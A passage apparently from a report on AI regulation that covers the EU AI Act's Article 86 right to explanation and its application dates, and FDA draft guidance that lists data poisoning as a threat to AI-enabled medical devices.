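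Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It covers most of the uses in Annex III but not medical devices as such. The right applies from 2 August 2026, according to the dates in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, but it may have little practical effect until December 2027, when the provisions that define high-risk systems start to apply. An explanation could also accurately describe how a model reached its decision even if the model had learned a false weight.

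In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices partly through nonbinding guidance. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists data poisoning as a threat and recommends that manufacturers describe how they protect against such risks. US law also exempts some decision-support software from device regulation if, among other conditions, health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Neither the AI Act nor the FDA's draft specifies how many altered records a weight must withstand.
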